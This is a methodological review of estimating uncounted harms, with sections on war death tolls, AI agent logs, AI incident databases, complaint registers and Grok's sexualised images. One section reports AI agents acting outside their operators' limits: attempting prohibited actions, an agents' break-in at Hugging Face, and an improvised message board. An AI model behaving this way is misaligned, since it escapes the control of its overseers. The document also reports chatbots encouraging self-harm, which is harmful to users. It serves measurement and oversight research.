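In *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) make two criticisms of the estimate. First, two of the three lists came from the ministry, so the study is only partly independent of the official figures. If the ministry's survey mostly reached families who had already dealt with a hospital, its two lists would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low. If the survey mostly reached families whose dead never got to a hospital, the estimate would be too high. The models can adjust for either problem, but the only evidence for the adjustment comes from the obituaries, the one list from outside the ministry.

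The second criticism is that the estimate depends heavily on the choice of model. Across the plausible models, the intervals ran from 47,457 to 88,332 deaths. Even the lowest figure is 25% above the official count, so the finding that the ministry undercounted holds for all of these models. The size of the undercount is less certain, as the official count could be missing anywhere from 20% to 57% of the deaths.

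### A household survey of the same war

Spagat and colleagues also ran a survey that did not use the ministry's lists. Interviewers visited 2,000 households between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. They could not enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they looked for families displaced from those places in the shelters and tent camps of Khan Younis and Deir al-Balah. One adult in each household listed everyone who had lived in the household on 6 October 2023, then reported what had happened to each person. Listing the members first makes it harder to add dead relatives from other households, whom another family might also report.

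The households had 9,729 members, of whom 393 had died violently. After weighting the sample to match Gaza's pre-war population, the researchers estimated 75,200 violent deaths, compared with the ministry's figure of 49,090.

| | Official count | Estimate | 95% interval | Share missing from official count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-recapture, to 30 June 2024 | 37,877 | 64,260 | 55,298–78,525 | 41% (32–52%) |
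| Household survey, to 5 January 2025 | 49,090 | 75,200 | 63,600–86,800 | 35% (23–43%) |

The survey covers six more months than the capture-recapture estimate, and the ministry's count rose by 11,213 in that time. If the ministry recorded every violent death in those months, the survey implies about 64,000 deaths by the end of June, almost exactly the capture-recapture estimate. If the ministry recorded the same share of deaths as before, the survey implies about 58,000, which is 10% lower. Both calculations assume that none of the deaths the ministry added in those months occurred before July. The two methods agree closely, given that they use different data and have different weaknesses. Under the second assumption, the survey's interval for the end of June runs from about 49,000 to 67,000, which is evidence against the models that put the toll near 88,000.

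The two totals use similar but not identical definitions. Both leave out deaths from hunger and disease, though the survey produced a separate estimate of 16,300 non-violent deaths, about 8,500 more than pre-war projections. The survey counts an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive, but relatives may have reported some of them as dead in the ministry's survey or in obituaries. Counting all of them as dead, which Spagat and colleagues consider implausible, would raise the survey's total to about 87,400. The survey also could not include households with no survivors. If anything, these two gaps make its estimate too low.

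But one of the ten interview teams recorded 100 of the 393 deaths, and without its data the estimate drops to 64,100. Spagat and colleagues kept the data because the team worked in heavily attacked areas and in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families, and because its supervised and unsupervised interviews gave similar results. Their reasons are sound, but the drop shows how much a survey of 2,000 households can depend on where a few interviewers go.

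### Kosovo, where a register came later

In 2002, Patrick Ball and colleagues used 4,400 documented deaths to estimate that 10,356 Kosovar Albanian civilians had died violently between 20 March and 20 June 1999, with a 95% interval of 9,002 to 12,122. HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation* reports that critics doubted so many deaths could have gone unrecorded, and that defence lawyers at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia called the estimate unscientific.

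The Humanitarian Law Center, a human rights group, then spent more than a decade compiling the Kosovo Memory Book, a register of everyone who died in the war. *Evaluation of the Database of the Kosovo Memory Book* (Ball and Krüger, 2014) compared the register with ten other databases and concluded that it was very unlikely to be missing more than a few tens of deaths. *A Triumph of Remembering* (Spagat, 2014) found 9,790 violent deaths in the register for the same three months, so the 2002 estimate was about 6% higher.

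The gap would be somewhat wider if both counts covered the same groups, because the register includes some military personnel and the estimate did not. False reports may explain part of the gap. The Center rejected 3,258 reported deaths over the years, and some of them were probably on the lists that Ball and colleagues used in 2002.

The estimate did less well for individual regions.

| Region | Estimate | Register | Difference |
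|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3,925 | 3,138 | +25% |
| South | 1,606 | 1,171 | +37% |
| East | 1,827 | 1,501 | +22% |
| West | 3,188 | 3,662 | −13% |

The total was therefore accurate partly because errors cancelled out. The estimate was also too high for the first weeks of the period and too low for the last. Spagat thinks chance can explain the regional differences but not the pattern over time, and suspects problems in the original lists. Anyone who wants to know whether deaths rose after an army adopted a new targeting system needs accurate figures for the periods before and after.

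The register can also be used to test the two estimates that Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues made from the same 4,400 deaths. They got 9,691 by treating two of the lists as independent, an assumption they could justify, and this is within about 1% of the register's figure. They got 16,941 by setting the four-way interaction to zero, which they could not justify. That estimate is 73% too high, although its very wide interval includes the register's figure. This is only one war, and because the register includes military deaths, the match is less exact than it looks.

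Ball co-wrote both the 2002 estimate and one of the evaluations of the register, and the Center commissioned both evaluations. A household survey by other researchers gives separate support, estimating 12,010 violent deaths between January 1998 and September 1999, compared with 12,965 in the register. But the survey's interval, 5,500 to 18,300, is so wide that the register could have missed thousands of deaths and still agreed with the survey.

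### The dispute over Peru

In 2003 Peru's truth commission estimated that 69,280 people had died in the 1980–2000 conflict between the state and the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. It attributed 31,331 deaths to the Shining Path and 20,458 to the state. The lists of victims were much better suited to estimating the state's killings than the Shining Path's. Of the 9,336 recorded victims of the Shining Path, 9,034 were on the commission's own list, and few were on any other. Because the lists overlapped so little, the analysts estimated the Shining Path's killings by subtracting their estimate for the state from their estimate for both sides combined.

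Rendon (2019), in *Capturing correctly*, objected to this indirect method and estimated the Shining Path's killings directly. Only nine of the 59 regions had enough overlap, so Rendon extrapolated from those to the rest of the country. Rendon estimated 48,000 deaths in all and attributed more of them to the state than to the Shining Path.

A later government list provides a partial check. Adding it to the commission's data brought the number of known Shining Path victims to 17,687. Manrique-Vallier and Ball (2019), who had both worked on the commission's estimate, pointed out that one of Rendon's estimates, 15,089, had to be wrong because it was lower than this count. Rendon replied that 17,687 was within the interval for the main estimate, 18,341, and much closer to that estimate than to the commission's 31,331.

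The combined lists contain 17,687 victims, which is a minimum, so an estimate's closeness to that number is not evidence that it is right. If the Shining Path killed only 18,341 people, the combined lists would include 96% of them, and lists that complete should share most of their names. But the commission's data had 9,336 Shining Path victims, the government's list had 12,442, and only 4,091 were on both. The two-list formula gives a total of about 28,400. For 18,341 to be right, the odds ratio between the lists would have to be 0.06, meaning that people on one list were far less likely than others to be on the other. The commission's figure requires an odds ratio of only about 1.3.

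Rendon's extrapolation probably came out low because of how it selected regions. Manrique-Vallier and Ball argue that lists are more likely to overlap in regions where they miss few deaths, so the nine usable regions were not typical. They tested the direct method in the district of Chungui, where an extra database existed. Without that database, the method gave an estimate of 206 victims, with an interval of 204 to 208, although the lists already named 422.

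That does not show the indirect method was sound. Rendon found that in 26 regions the commission's chosen models predicted a negative number of killings for at least one combination of lists. *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (2019), by Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, replaced the method with a latent-class model and used up to seven lists. The model needs prior beliefs about how likely each list was to record a death. With slightly optimistic beliefs, which the researchers recommend, the total is 58,234, with an interval of 56,741 to 61,289. With mostly neutral beliefs it is 65,958, with an interval of 61,462 to 75,387. A reader who saw only the first interval would think the total was known to within about 5%, but the two intervals do not overlap, even though they come from the same data and type of model.

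The comparison between the two sides is more reliable than the total. The Shining Path is estimated to have killed about 34,000 people under either set of beliefs, while the estimate for the state is 22,331 or 29,391. The probability that the Shining Path killed more people is close to 100% with the lower state estimate and about 90% with the higher one.

The records lacked a perpetrator for 3,216 of the 34,962 known victims. The commission had put these cases in a category with minor perpetrators, which understated the killings by both main sides. The 2019 model instead estimated a likely perpetrator for each person from the combination of lists that included them. An analyst could use the same technique to divide deaths between AI-assisted strikes and others. But it assumes that, among people on the same lists, the records omit each perpetrator equally often. That assumption would fail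 if a military kept its use of AI secret, because most of the deaths with no recorded cause would be from AI-assisted strikes.

### AI agents whose actions somebody counted

In November 2026, Theodoro tested capture-recapture on the logs of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by calling other software. An action here means a call that changes something or sends data out. A separate program counted every action. The estimate did not use that count, so it could be checked against the true total.

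The test system replayed recorded agent sessions in runs of about two minutes and kept three records of each run: a log from the agents' side, a log from the servers that received their calls, and the end state, meaning what had changed by the end of the run. The end state doesn't show actions that later ones undid or overwrote. In the main test, Theodoro simultaneously shut down the components that forwarded the two logs and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. On average, 7% of a run's 316 to 353 actions were missing from all three records.

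Theodoro fixed the method and the pass mark before the runs. The method combines the two logs into one list, uses the end state as the second, applies the two-list formula, and widens the interval to allow for records lost in batches. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%. Estimates were typically off by about four actions, and intervals were typically 32 actions wide.

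Theodoro planned 300 runs but excluded 23 for technical faults, mostly when the laptop running them had gone to sleep or was low on battery. The test required 95% confidence that the interval would hold at least 90% of the time. The remaining 277 runs meet that standard. If all 23 excluded runs count as failures, the interval held in 269 of 300 runs, or about 90%, which is too few to give that confidence. The exclusions probably did not improve the result much, since 20 of the excluded runs left full records and the interval held in 19 of them. A more serious limitation is that the runs reused the same 216 sessions, so they are not independent tests.

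Without the end state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. The two logs had lost records in the same outages, so the surviving records mostly matched, which made the formula's estimate of missing records too low. The estimates were too low by 54 actions on average, and the intervals were typically less than four actions wide. The ministry's two lists in Gaza could have a similar problem if the same events, such as a hospital collapse or a communications blackout, kept deaths off both. The obituaries would then be needed to correct for the shared gaps, as the end state was here.

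#### Failures that leave no sign

Theodoro also tested the method on simulated losses, where it failed in several ways without any warning in its output. When the software matched records by an exact identifier, the interval contained the true value in 95% of trials in both environments. When it matched them by what an action did, that fell to 89% in one environment and 40% in the other. When the logs lost records in blocks of twelve, an interval without the extra widening contained the true value in 56% of trials.

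Small departures from independence were the most misleading because they gave an analyst no reason to distrust the interval. When losses were 20% heavier among actions that the end state could not show, the interval contained the true value in only 19% of trials, yet it was barely wider than before. When losses were 80% heavier, it contained the true value in 91% of trials, but only because it had grown from about 39 actions wide to about 1,900, wide enough that an analyst would distrust it.

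Theodoro concludes that a count of this kind is valid only if six conditions hold. The auditor must not have a trusted counter, since an auditor who has one should generally use it instead. The records must match exactly. At least two logs must list each action separately and must not lose whole batches at once. One record must be of a different kind from the others. Actions that the other logs lose together must be as likely to appear in that record as any other action. The interval must allow for losses in blocks. An auditor has to check these conditions by examining how the system produces its logs, because the estimate can look just as convincing when they are not met.

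An outsider studying a closed AI system does not have its logs and cannot see how they are made. For casualty lists, the nearest equivalent to seeing how logs are made is knowing how each organisation collected its names. That knowledge made the successful assumption in Kosovo defensible.

The agent test was also easier than estimating deaths in a war, because so few actions were missing that a wrong assumption about the odds ratio had little effect on the total. In half the runs, the odds ratio that would have given the exact total was within a factor of 1.25 of 1, the value for independent lists. If the true odds ratio is 1.25 and an analyst assumes 1, the estimate of unrecorded cases is a fifth too low. With 7% of actions unrecorded, that makes the total about 1.4% too low. In Kosovo, where 55% of the deaths in the register were missing from the original lists, the same mistake would make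 the total 11% too low.

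## Incident databases and reports from the public

Capture-recapture needs lists of harms, and for most AI systems the only public lists are incident databases. Some are catalogues, which collect news stories about harm from any AI system. Others are registers, which collect reports from individuals about one product, as health authorities do for vaccines and drugs. Most AI incident databases are catalogues, and the main ones are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Registers are better suited to estimating rates, because the people who might report are the users of a known product.

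### How a news story becomes an entry

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database (AIID) a link to an article. Editors decide whether it describes a harm or near miss involving AI, and whether to file it as a new incident or add it to an existing one. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the database. Of the 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom sent in stories they happened to read. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that most submitters had sent a single report and a handful had sent hundreds. The most prolific were current or former AIID editors, so the number of entries in a year depends partly on how much time those few people had.

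The OECD monitor is automated. A news-tracking service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. This yields far more entries, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards as of the same count. Editors compile the AIAAIC Repository by hand and include controversies as well as incidents. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) pooled 9,705 entries from all three catalogues without removing duplicates, so one event could count three times.

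Duplicates also occur within a catalogue. The OECD monitor groups articles only if they appear within about four days of each other, so a death, the lawsuit that follows and the settlement a year later can be counted as three incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite stories, which describe a trend or a warning instead of one event, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, a threefold rise compared with an almost tenfold rise in entries.

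The opposite problem is an entry that covers many harms. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, in which officials relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm wrongly accused families of fraud. Editors could treat this as one incident or as one per family, and nobody can say exactly when it began or ended. Car crashes often get an entry each, so a count of entries can give one crash the same weight as the whole scandal.

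Before a harm reaches a catalogue, someone has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and tell a reporter or another outlet. The catalogue then has to pick up the story, which must fit its definition of an incident. If 70% of the harms reaching each of these six stages got past it, the catalogue would contain about 12% of all harms. The share varies widely between kinds of harm. A catalogue will probably include a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in English but miss a credit-scoring model that marks down certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that these databases over-represent large companies from the English-speaking world. A long list of incidents for one company may mostly reflect how much journalists write about it.

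A few prolific publishers can also affect the mix of records in a catalogue. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of failures involving AI agents and related systems. In its main group of 336 records, 24% involved actual harm, and most of the rest were demonstrations or vulnerabilities that researchers had found. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the share involving actual harm to 40%, though neither figure is an estimate of how often agents do harm.

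### Can two catalogues show what both missed?

If two catalogues both draw on news reports, applying capture-recapture to their overlap estimates the number of harms reported in the news, not the total number. Suppose an AI product harms 1,000 people in a year and journalists write about 100 of them. One catalogue includes 60 of those 100 and another includes 50, and because their editors choose independently, 30 are in both. The two-list formula gives 60 × 50 / 30 = 100.

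The estimate of 100 is right for cases in the press, but it leaves out the 900 that no journalist covered. The catalogues are independent among the 100 reported cases but strongly dependent among all 1,000, where the odds ratio between them is 46. With real catalogues the estimate would probably be below 100, because famous cases are likely to be in both. Mengesha and colleagues found six individual chatbot cases for 2025 in the AIID and three in the OECD monitor. If all three are among the six, the formula gives a total of six, which would misleadingly imply that no case in the United States went unrecorded.

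Kumar and colleagues had 602 candidate records from 17 kinds of source and merged 115 duplicates. They warn that they can't use the duplicates to estimate how many events went undisclosed, because the sources overlap and are not a random sample. The overlap between catalogues can at best measure how completely they cover the news. To estimate harm, an analyst needs a second list compiled independently of news reports, such as coroners' records or complaints to a regulator. Lawsuits are a weaker choice because they often lead to news stories.

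### From counts to trends

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to use catalogues without treating their counts as rates. It has four steps.

The analyst begins with a monitoring question that names a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. In the main example, the subjects are conversations between US users and chatbots, and the opportunity arises when the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year. Writing these down prevents the analyst from counting deaths in one year and bad replies in the next.

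The analyst next estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available. Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports, ranks highest. If no such source exists, the analyst combines partial sources or, if that isn't possible, asks experts for a plausible range. If the top of the range is more than 100 times the bottom, or the experts can't agree, the analyst gives no estimate. Incident catalogues supply only a minimum for the harm.

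The analyst then compares the trends in harm and exposure. If harm grows more slowly than exposure, harm per exposure is falling, even though more people may be getting hurt. Finally, the analyst uses the two trends to place the question in one of four trajectories.

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

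The analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of two means the true value probably lies between half and double the estimate. A simulation draws many values from these ranges and calculates how much weight each trajectory gets. Some weight goes to "unclassifiable" if a trend is nearly flat or its direction is unclear.

#### Chatbots and self-harm

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
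| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| Harms described in those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

The increase in the second row comes almost entirely from two composite stories, one about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking and one about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. Individual cases rose from two to six. Numbers this small are consistent with anything from a halving of the underlying rate to a thirtyfold rise.

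The estimates in the lower rows come from other sources. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this share to their estimates of weekly US chatbot users, which were 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They used OpenAI's tests of successive models to estimate that 60% of the replies were harmful until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

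On these figures, harm grew about 1.7-fold while exposure tripled. The trajectory is classified as "mitigating", with medium confidence. In the simulation, "mitigating" has a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6%, and "escalating" 9.8%.

The catalogue contributed very little to this result, since even 110,025 harms is far below 4 million. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the harmful share, so if the true number of users in both years were half as large, both estimates would halve and the share would stay the same. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore rests mainly on one company's tests of its own models on difficult conversations, with the results extended to all its competitors. The simulation also draws harm and exposure as if they were unrelated, so its weights are rough.

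Annual totals show more harm in 2025 than in 2024, but they don't show how it changed during the year. If the number of users grew steadily through 2025, the same assumptions imply about 270,000 harmful conversations in January, 640,000 in July and 130,000 in December, which is about half the January level.

Outcomes may also have worsened for some users without this showing in the average. Most of the publicised suicides involved teenagers, many of whom use companion apps that try to be agreeable, and OpenAI's tests did not cover those apps. The catalogued cases are mostly deaths and injuries, whereas the estimates are of harmful conversations, so one could fall without the other falling.

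#### Where the framework gives an answer

For driverless cars, Mengesha and colleagues could measure harm using the crash reports that US law requires. The reports covered 537 incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Estimated mileage rose faster, from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. In the simulation, "mitigating" has a weight of 91%.

Wrongful arrests after a facial-recognition match were unclassifiable because nobody systematically counts the searches by state and local police, who carry out most of them. The AIID had six matching entries for 2022 and six for 2024, and the 2024 entries described between 15 and 71 arrests. Cyberattacks on large financial firms and investment scams using deepfakes were also unclassifiable, because attackers do not disclose their failed attempts. For the two questions that could be answered, key figures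 were public, either by law or because a company had released them.

### Registers of individual complaints

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) accepts reports from patients and requires them from manufacturers and health workers. MedWatch, the US system for drugs, has different forms for different kinds of reporter. An entry means that something bad happened after someone took the product, whether or not the product caused it. A heart problem the day after a vaccination may be a coincidence. Similarly, a complaint about a refused loan may come from someone who could not have repaid it.

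The probability that an incident is recorded varies widely. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. For mass-market fraud, older surveys cited by Mengesha and colleagues suggest that about 4.8% of victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Complaints can also duplicate each other. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that totals reported under the EU's Digital Services Act may count several notices about one incident.

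The chance that an AI register records a given incident would probably be unknown. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) show that such a register could still be used to show whether one group suffers more harm than others, by comparing the group's share of reports with its share of users.

#### The bound on relative risk

Let $H$ be the harm rate among all users and $\rho$ the number of reports per harm, and write $H_G$ and $\rho_G$ for the same quantities in group $G$. Members of the group file $H_G\,\rho_G$ reports per person, and users as a whole file $H\rho$. The ratio of these two rates equals the group's share of reports, $w_G$, divided by its share of users, $u_G$:

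$$\frac{w_G}{u_G} = \frac{H_G}{H} \times \frac{\rho_G}{\rho}$$

The relative risk is $H_G/H$, the group's harm rate divided by the average. Suppose the left-hand side is at least $\beta$, and the group files at most $b$ times as many reports per harm as users in general. Then

$$\frac{H_G}{H} \ge \frac{\beta}{b}$$

If a group makes up 20% of users but files 35% of reports, it is over-represented by a factor of 1.75. Out of 1,000 reports, the group files 350, but based on its size alone, 200 would be expected. If $b$ is 1.25, a greater readiness to report could raise the 200 to at most 250. To explain the other 100, the group's relative risk must be at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, which means a harm rate at least 40% above average.

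The overall level of reporting cancels out, so the bound holds whether one harmed person in ten reports or one in a thousand. But the bound does not give the absolute harm rate, which could be 1.4% in the group and 1% overall, or 70% and 50%. Dai and colleagues also derive a formula for the absolute rate, but it requires knowing how often harmed and unharmed people report, which the register does not show.

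Reports arrive one at a time, and an analyst who checks for a pattern after each one will eventually find one by chance. One test limits this risk by using an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the next report will come from a particular group. The odds are set so that the gambler can't expect to profit unless the group's over-representation exceeds a chosen threshold $\beta$. If it doesn't, the chance of the gambler ever reaching $290 is at most 1 in 290. An analyst who runs this test on 29 groups, and flags a group only when its gambler reaches $290, therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

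#### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues ran the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They compared 29 groups defined by age and sex. With $\beta$ set at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk. However, the researchers had the benefit of hindsight, since they knew which illness to look for. Publicity could also distort such a test, because doctors who hear that young men are at risk may report a larger share of the cases in that group.

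The mortgage test used real loan applications to three large US lenders in 2019, but the complaints were simulated. Harm meant being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and the test compared 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. In one of the three simulations, applicants in good financial health were the most likely to complain. In another, everyone who was refused a loan complained. In the third, applicants in the worst financial health were the most likely to complain. With $\beta$ at 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 403 to 638 complaints. The groups it flagged had an average true relative risk of 1.65 to 1.70.

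Some results were worse. A faster test that relies on a large-sample approximation, run with $\beta$ at 1.6 on the third pattern, flagged groups whose average relative risk was only 1.05. The conclusions also depend heavily on $b$. The group most inclined to complain filed 1.4, 2.3 or 2.7 times as many reports per harm as average, depending on the pattern, so a limit of 1.25 would have been too low for all three. With $b$ at 2.3, an over-representation of 1.75 gives a lower bound of 0.76, so the group may be harmed less often than average. An analyst needs evidence for $b$ from outside the register, perhaps from a survey of harmed people on whether they complained.

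An outsider applying the method to a closed AI system would need both a register for that product and each group's share of its users. A survey can estimate these shares, so they may be easier to obtain than the total amount of use.

### What reporting laws will add

Compulsory reports could provide a list that does not depend on journalists, although the authorities do not have to publish them.

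| Law | Who must report | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Compliance deadlines of 2 December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for others |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Providers | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A few leading developers | In force, signed September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A few leading developers | From January 2027 |

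In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted amendments that extended deadlines under the EU AI Act to December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments mostly bought time. The start date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models did not change, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). Because of the delay, reports about high-risk systems, which include many of the tools that make decisions about people, are unlikely to arrive in large numbers before the end of 2027.

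Even then, Mengesha and colleagues point out, reports will go to different authorities with no duty to combine them, and the definition of a "serious incident" leaves out many grave harms. The American laws cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Wei and Heim also count a Chinese rule as an incident-reporting mandate. Since August 2023, it has required providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems and to tell the government about illegal content, which is not the same as harm.

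Companies sometimes report more than they must. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes one such filing under the EU AI Act. If companies do this mainly after bad publicity, their reports will overlap heavily with press coverage.

Confidential reports could still help with estimation if a regulator matched them against the AIID and published only the size of each list and the number of incidents on both. Company reports may start from internal logs, so the two lists would share fewer sources than two news catalogues do. The regulator would have to check how many reports companies filed only after a journalist called. The EU Act also provides for complaints from individuals. These could become a register of the kind Dai and colleagues describe if authorities recorded which system each complaint concerned.

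### What published agent incidents leave out

An error rate can't be calculated from incident reports, however many there are, if they omit the necessary figures. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 22 incidents, disclosed between January 2025 and September 2026, in which AI agents acted, or tried to act, outside the limits their operators set. One was the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Of the 22 incidents, 21 happened in tests or training, where developers had unusually good records, and only one happened in ordinary deployment.

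Bouke writes the chance of an escape at each step as $a \times b$, where $a$ is the chance that the agent attempts something out of bounds and $b$ (unrelated to the $b$ for complaints) is the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. An agent that tries in half of all steps and succeeds in 2% of those attempts needs better training. One that tries in 1% of steps and always succeeds has the same escape rate but needs better barriers.

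The incident reports are not enough to estimate either part. In 20 of the 22 cases the environment let an out-of-bounds action take effect, but the reports do not give the number of earlier attempts or the number that the environment blocked. A report written after a successful escape records the attempt that worked. In one evaluation that recorded both attempts and successes, agents attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three, so a list of successes would have missed most of the attempts.

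Nine of the 22 reports lack enough detail to tell whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules, and five lack enough to tell whether it tried to stop. Some are vague enough that readers disagree about what they contain. A second reader judged whether the task was possible in all 22 reports and agreed with the first reader in only 55% of cases.

One published figure does support a comparison. In the run-up to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents set up an improvised message board during an evaluation with 898 tasks, 198 of which (22%) no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed there. Dividing each group's share of the discussed tasks by its share of all tasks, as with complaints and users, gives 4.2 for unsolved tasks and 0.09 for the others. Bouke's ratio is therefore 47, meaning an unsolved task was 47 times as likely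 as a solved one to be discussed. This suggests what sets off the behaviour but doesn't show how often it happens.

Bouke proposes that future incident reports state, at minimum, whether the task was possible within the rules, whether the agent had a way to stop and used it, which weakness let the agent through, how many agents took part, and when people detected and disclosed the event. This list omits the number of attempts, which an outsider would need to calculate a rate. Bouke also recommends a more detailed log, with one row for every step an agent takes, that would include this number.

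## Sampling outputs that users publish

Incident reports usually leave out cases where nothing went wrong. But some AI systems produce much of their output in public, where an outsider can collect both harmless and harmful outputs and calculate the proportion that are harmful. This works best when outputs become public whatever they contain, and much less well when users choose which ones to share, because they tend to share the alarming ones.

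### From a sample to a total

The analyst defines a population, such as every image that one account posted between two dates, and draws a random sample from it. A person or a program then checks each sampled post against a written definition of harm. To estimate the total number of harmful posts, the analyst multiplies the harmful share of the sample by the number of posts in the population.

Samples often run to tens of thousands of posts, so analysts use AI models to classify them, and the models make mistakes. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of harmful posts that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless posts that it correctly leaves alone. If $\pi$ is the true share of harmful posts, the classifier will flag a share

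$$q = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})$$

The first term is the harmful posts it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for $\pi$ gives the correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use for surveys with imperfect medical tests:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

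Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 5% of posts. The true share of harmful posts is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.87, or about 2.3%. Out of 10,000 posts, about 230 are harmful and the classifier flags 207 of them, but it also flags 293 of the 9,770 harmless ones. So about 59% of its flags are wrong, even though it classifies about 97% of all posts correctly.

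When harmful posts are this rare, the estimated true share depends mainly on the specificity. It would be 3.4% at a specificity of 0.98 and zero at 0.95. Analysts measure specificity by labelling posts by hand, but a small check is of little use. If they look at 100 harmless posts and find three wrongly flagged, the specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.91 to 0.99, which puts the true share between zero and nearly 5%. The correction matters less when harmful posts are common. With the original error rates, a flagged share of 65% gives a true share of 71%.

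A classifier's error rates can also change from one kind of post to another. Analysts can hand-check random samples of the flagged and unflagged posts in their own study instead of using error rates measured elsewhere. In the example, they would find that about 41% of flagged posts and 0.24% of unflagged posts are harmful, and 5% × 41% + 95% × 0.24% again gives 2.3%.

### Grok's images on X

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, with its own account on the social network X. When a user tags it under a post and asks for an image, it normally replies in public. At the end of December 2025, X introduced a feature for altering photographs of real people, and users began asking Grok to put women and children in bikinis or remove their clothes. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an investigation for The New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson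 (2026) found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting on that date.

Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. The European non-profit AI Forensics published the first large analysis, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). Bouchaud collected 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January without filtering them by content, and used Google's Gemini model to describe each one. Gemini described 53% of them as showing a person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. Bouchaud also checked 100 images by hand and found similar proportions, though a check that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

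The researcher Genevieve Oh looked at the images Grok posted over 24 hours in early January. According to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), Oh counted about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying".

Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and reviewed a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women, and applied that share to the 4.4 million images.

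The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images it estimated Grok had made between 29 December and 8 January. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, which scales up to 3,002,712, and 101 that appeared to show children, which scales up to 23,338.

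| Source | Images examined | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
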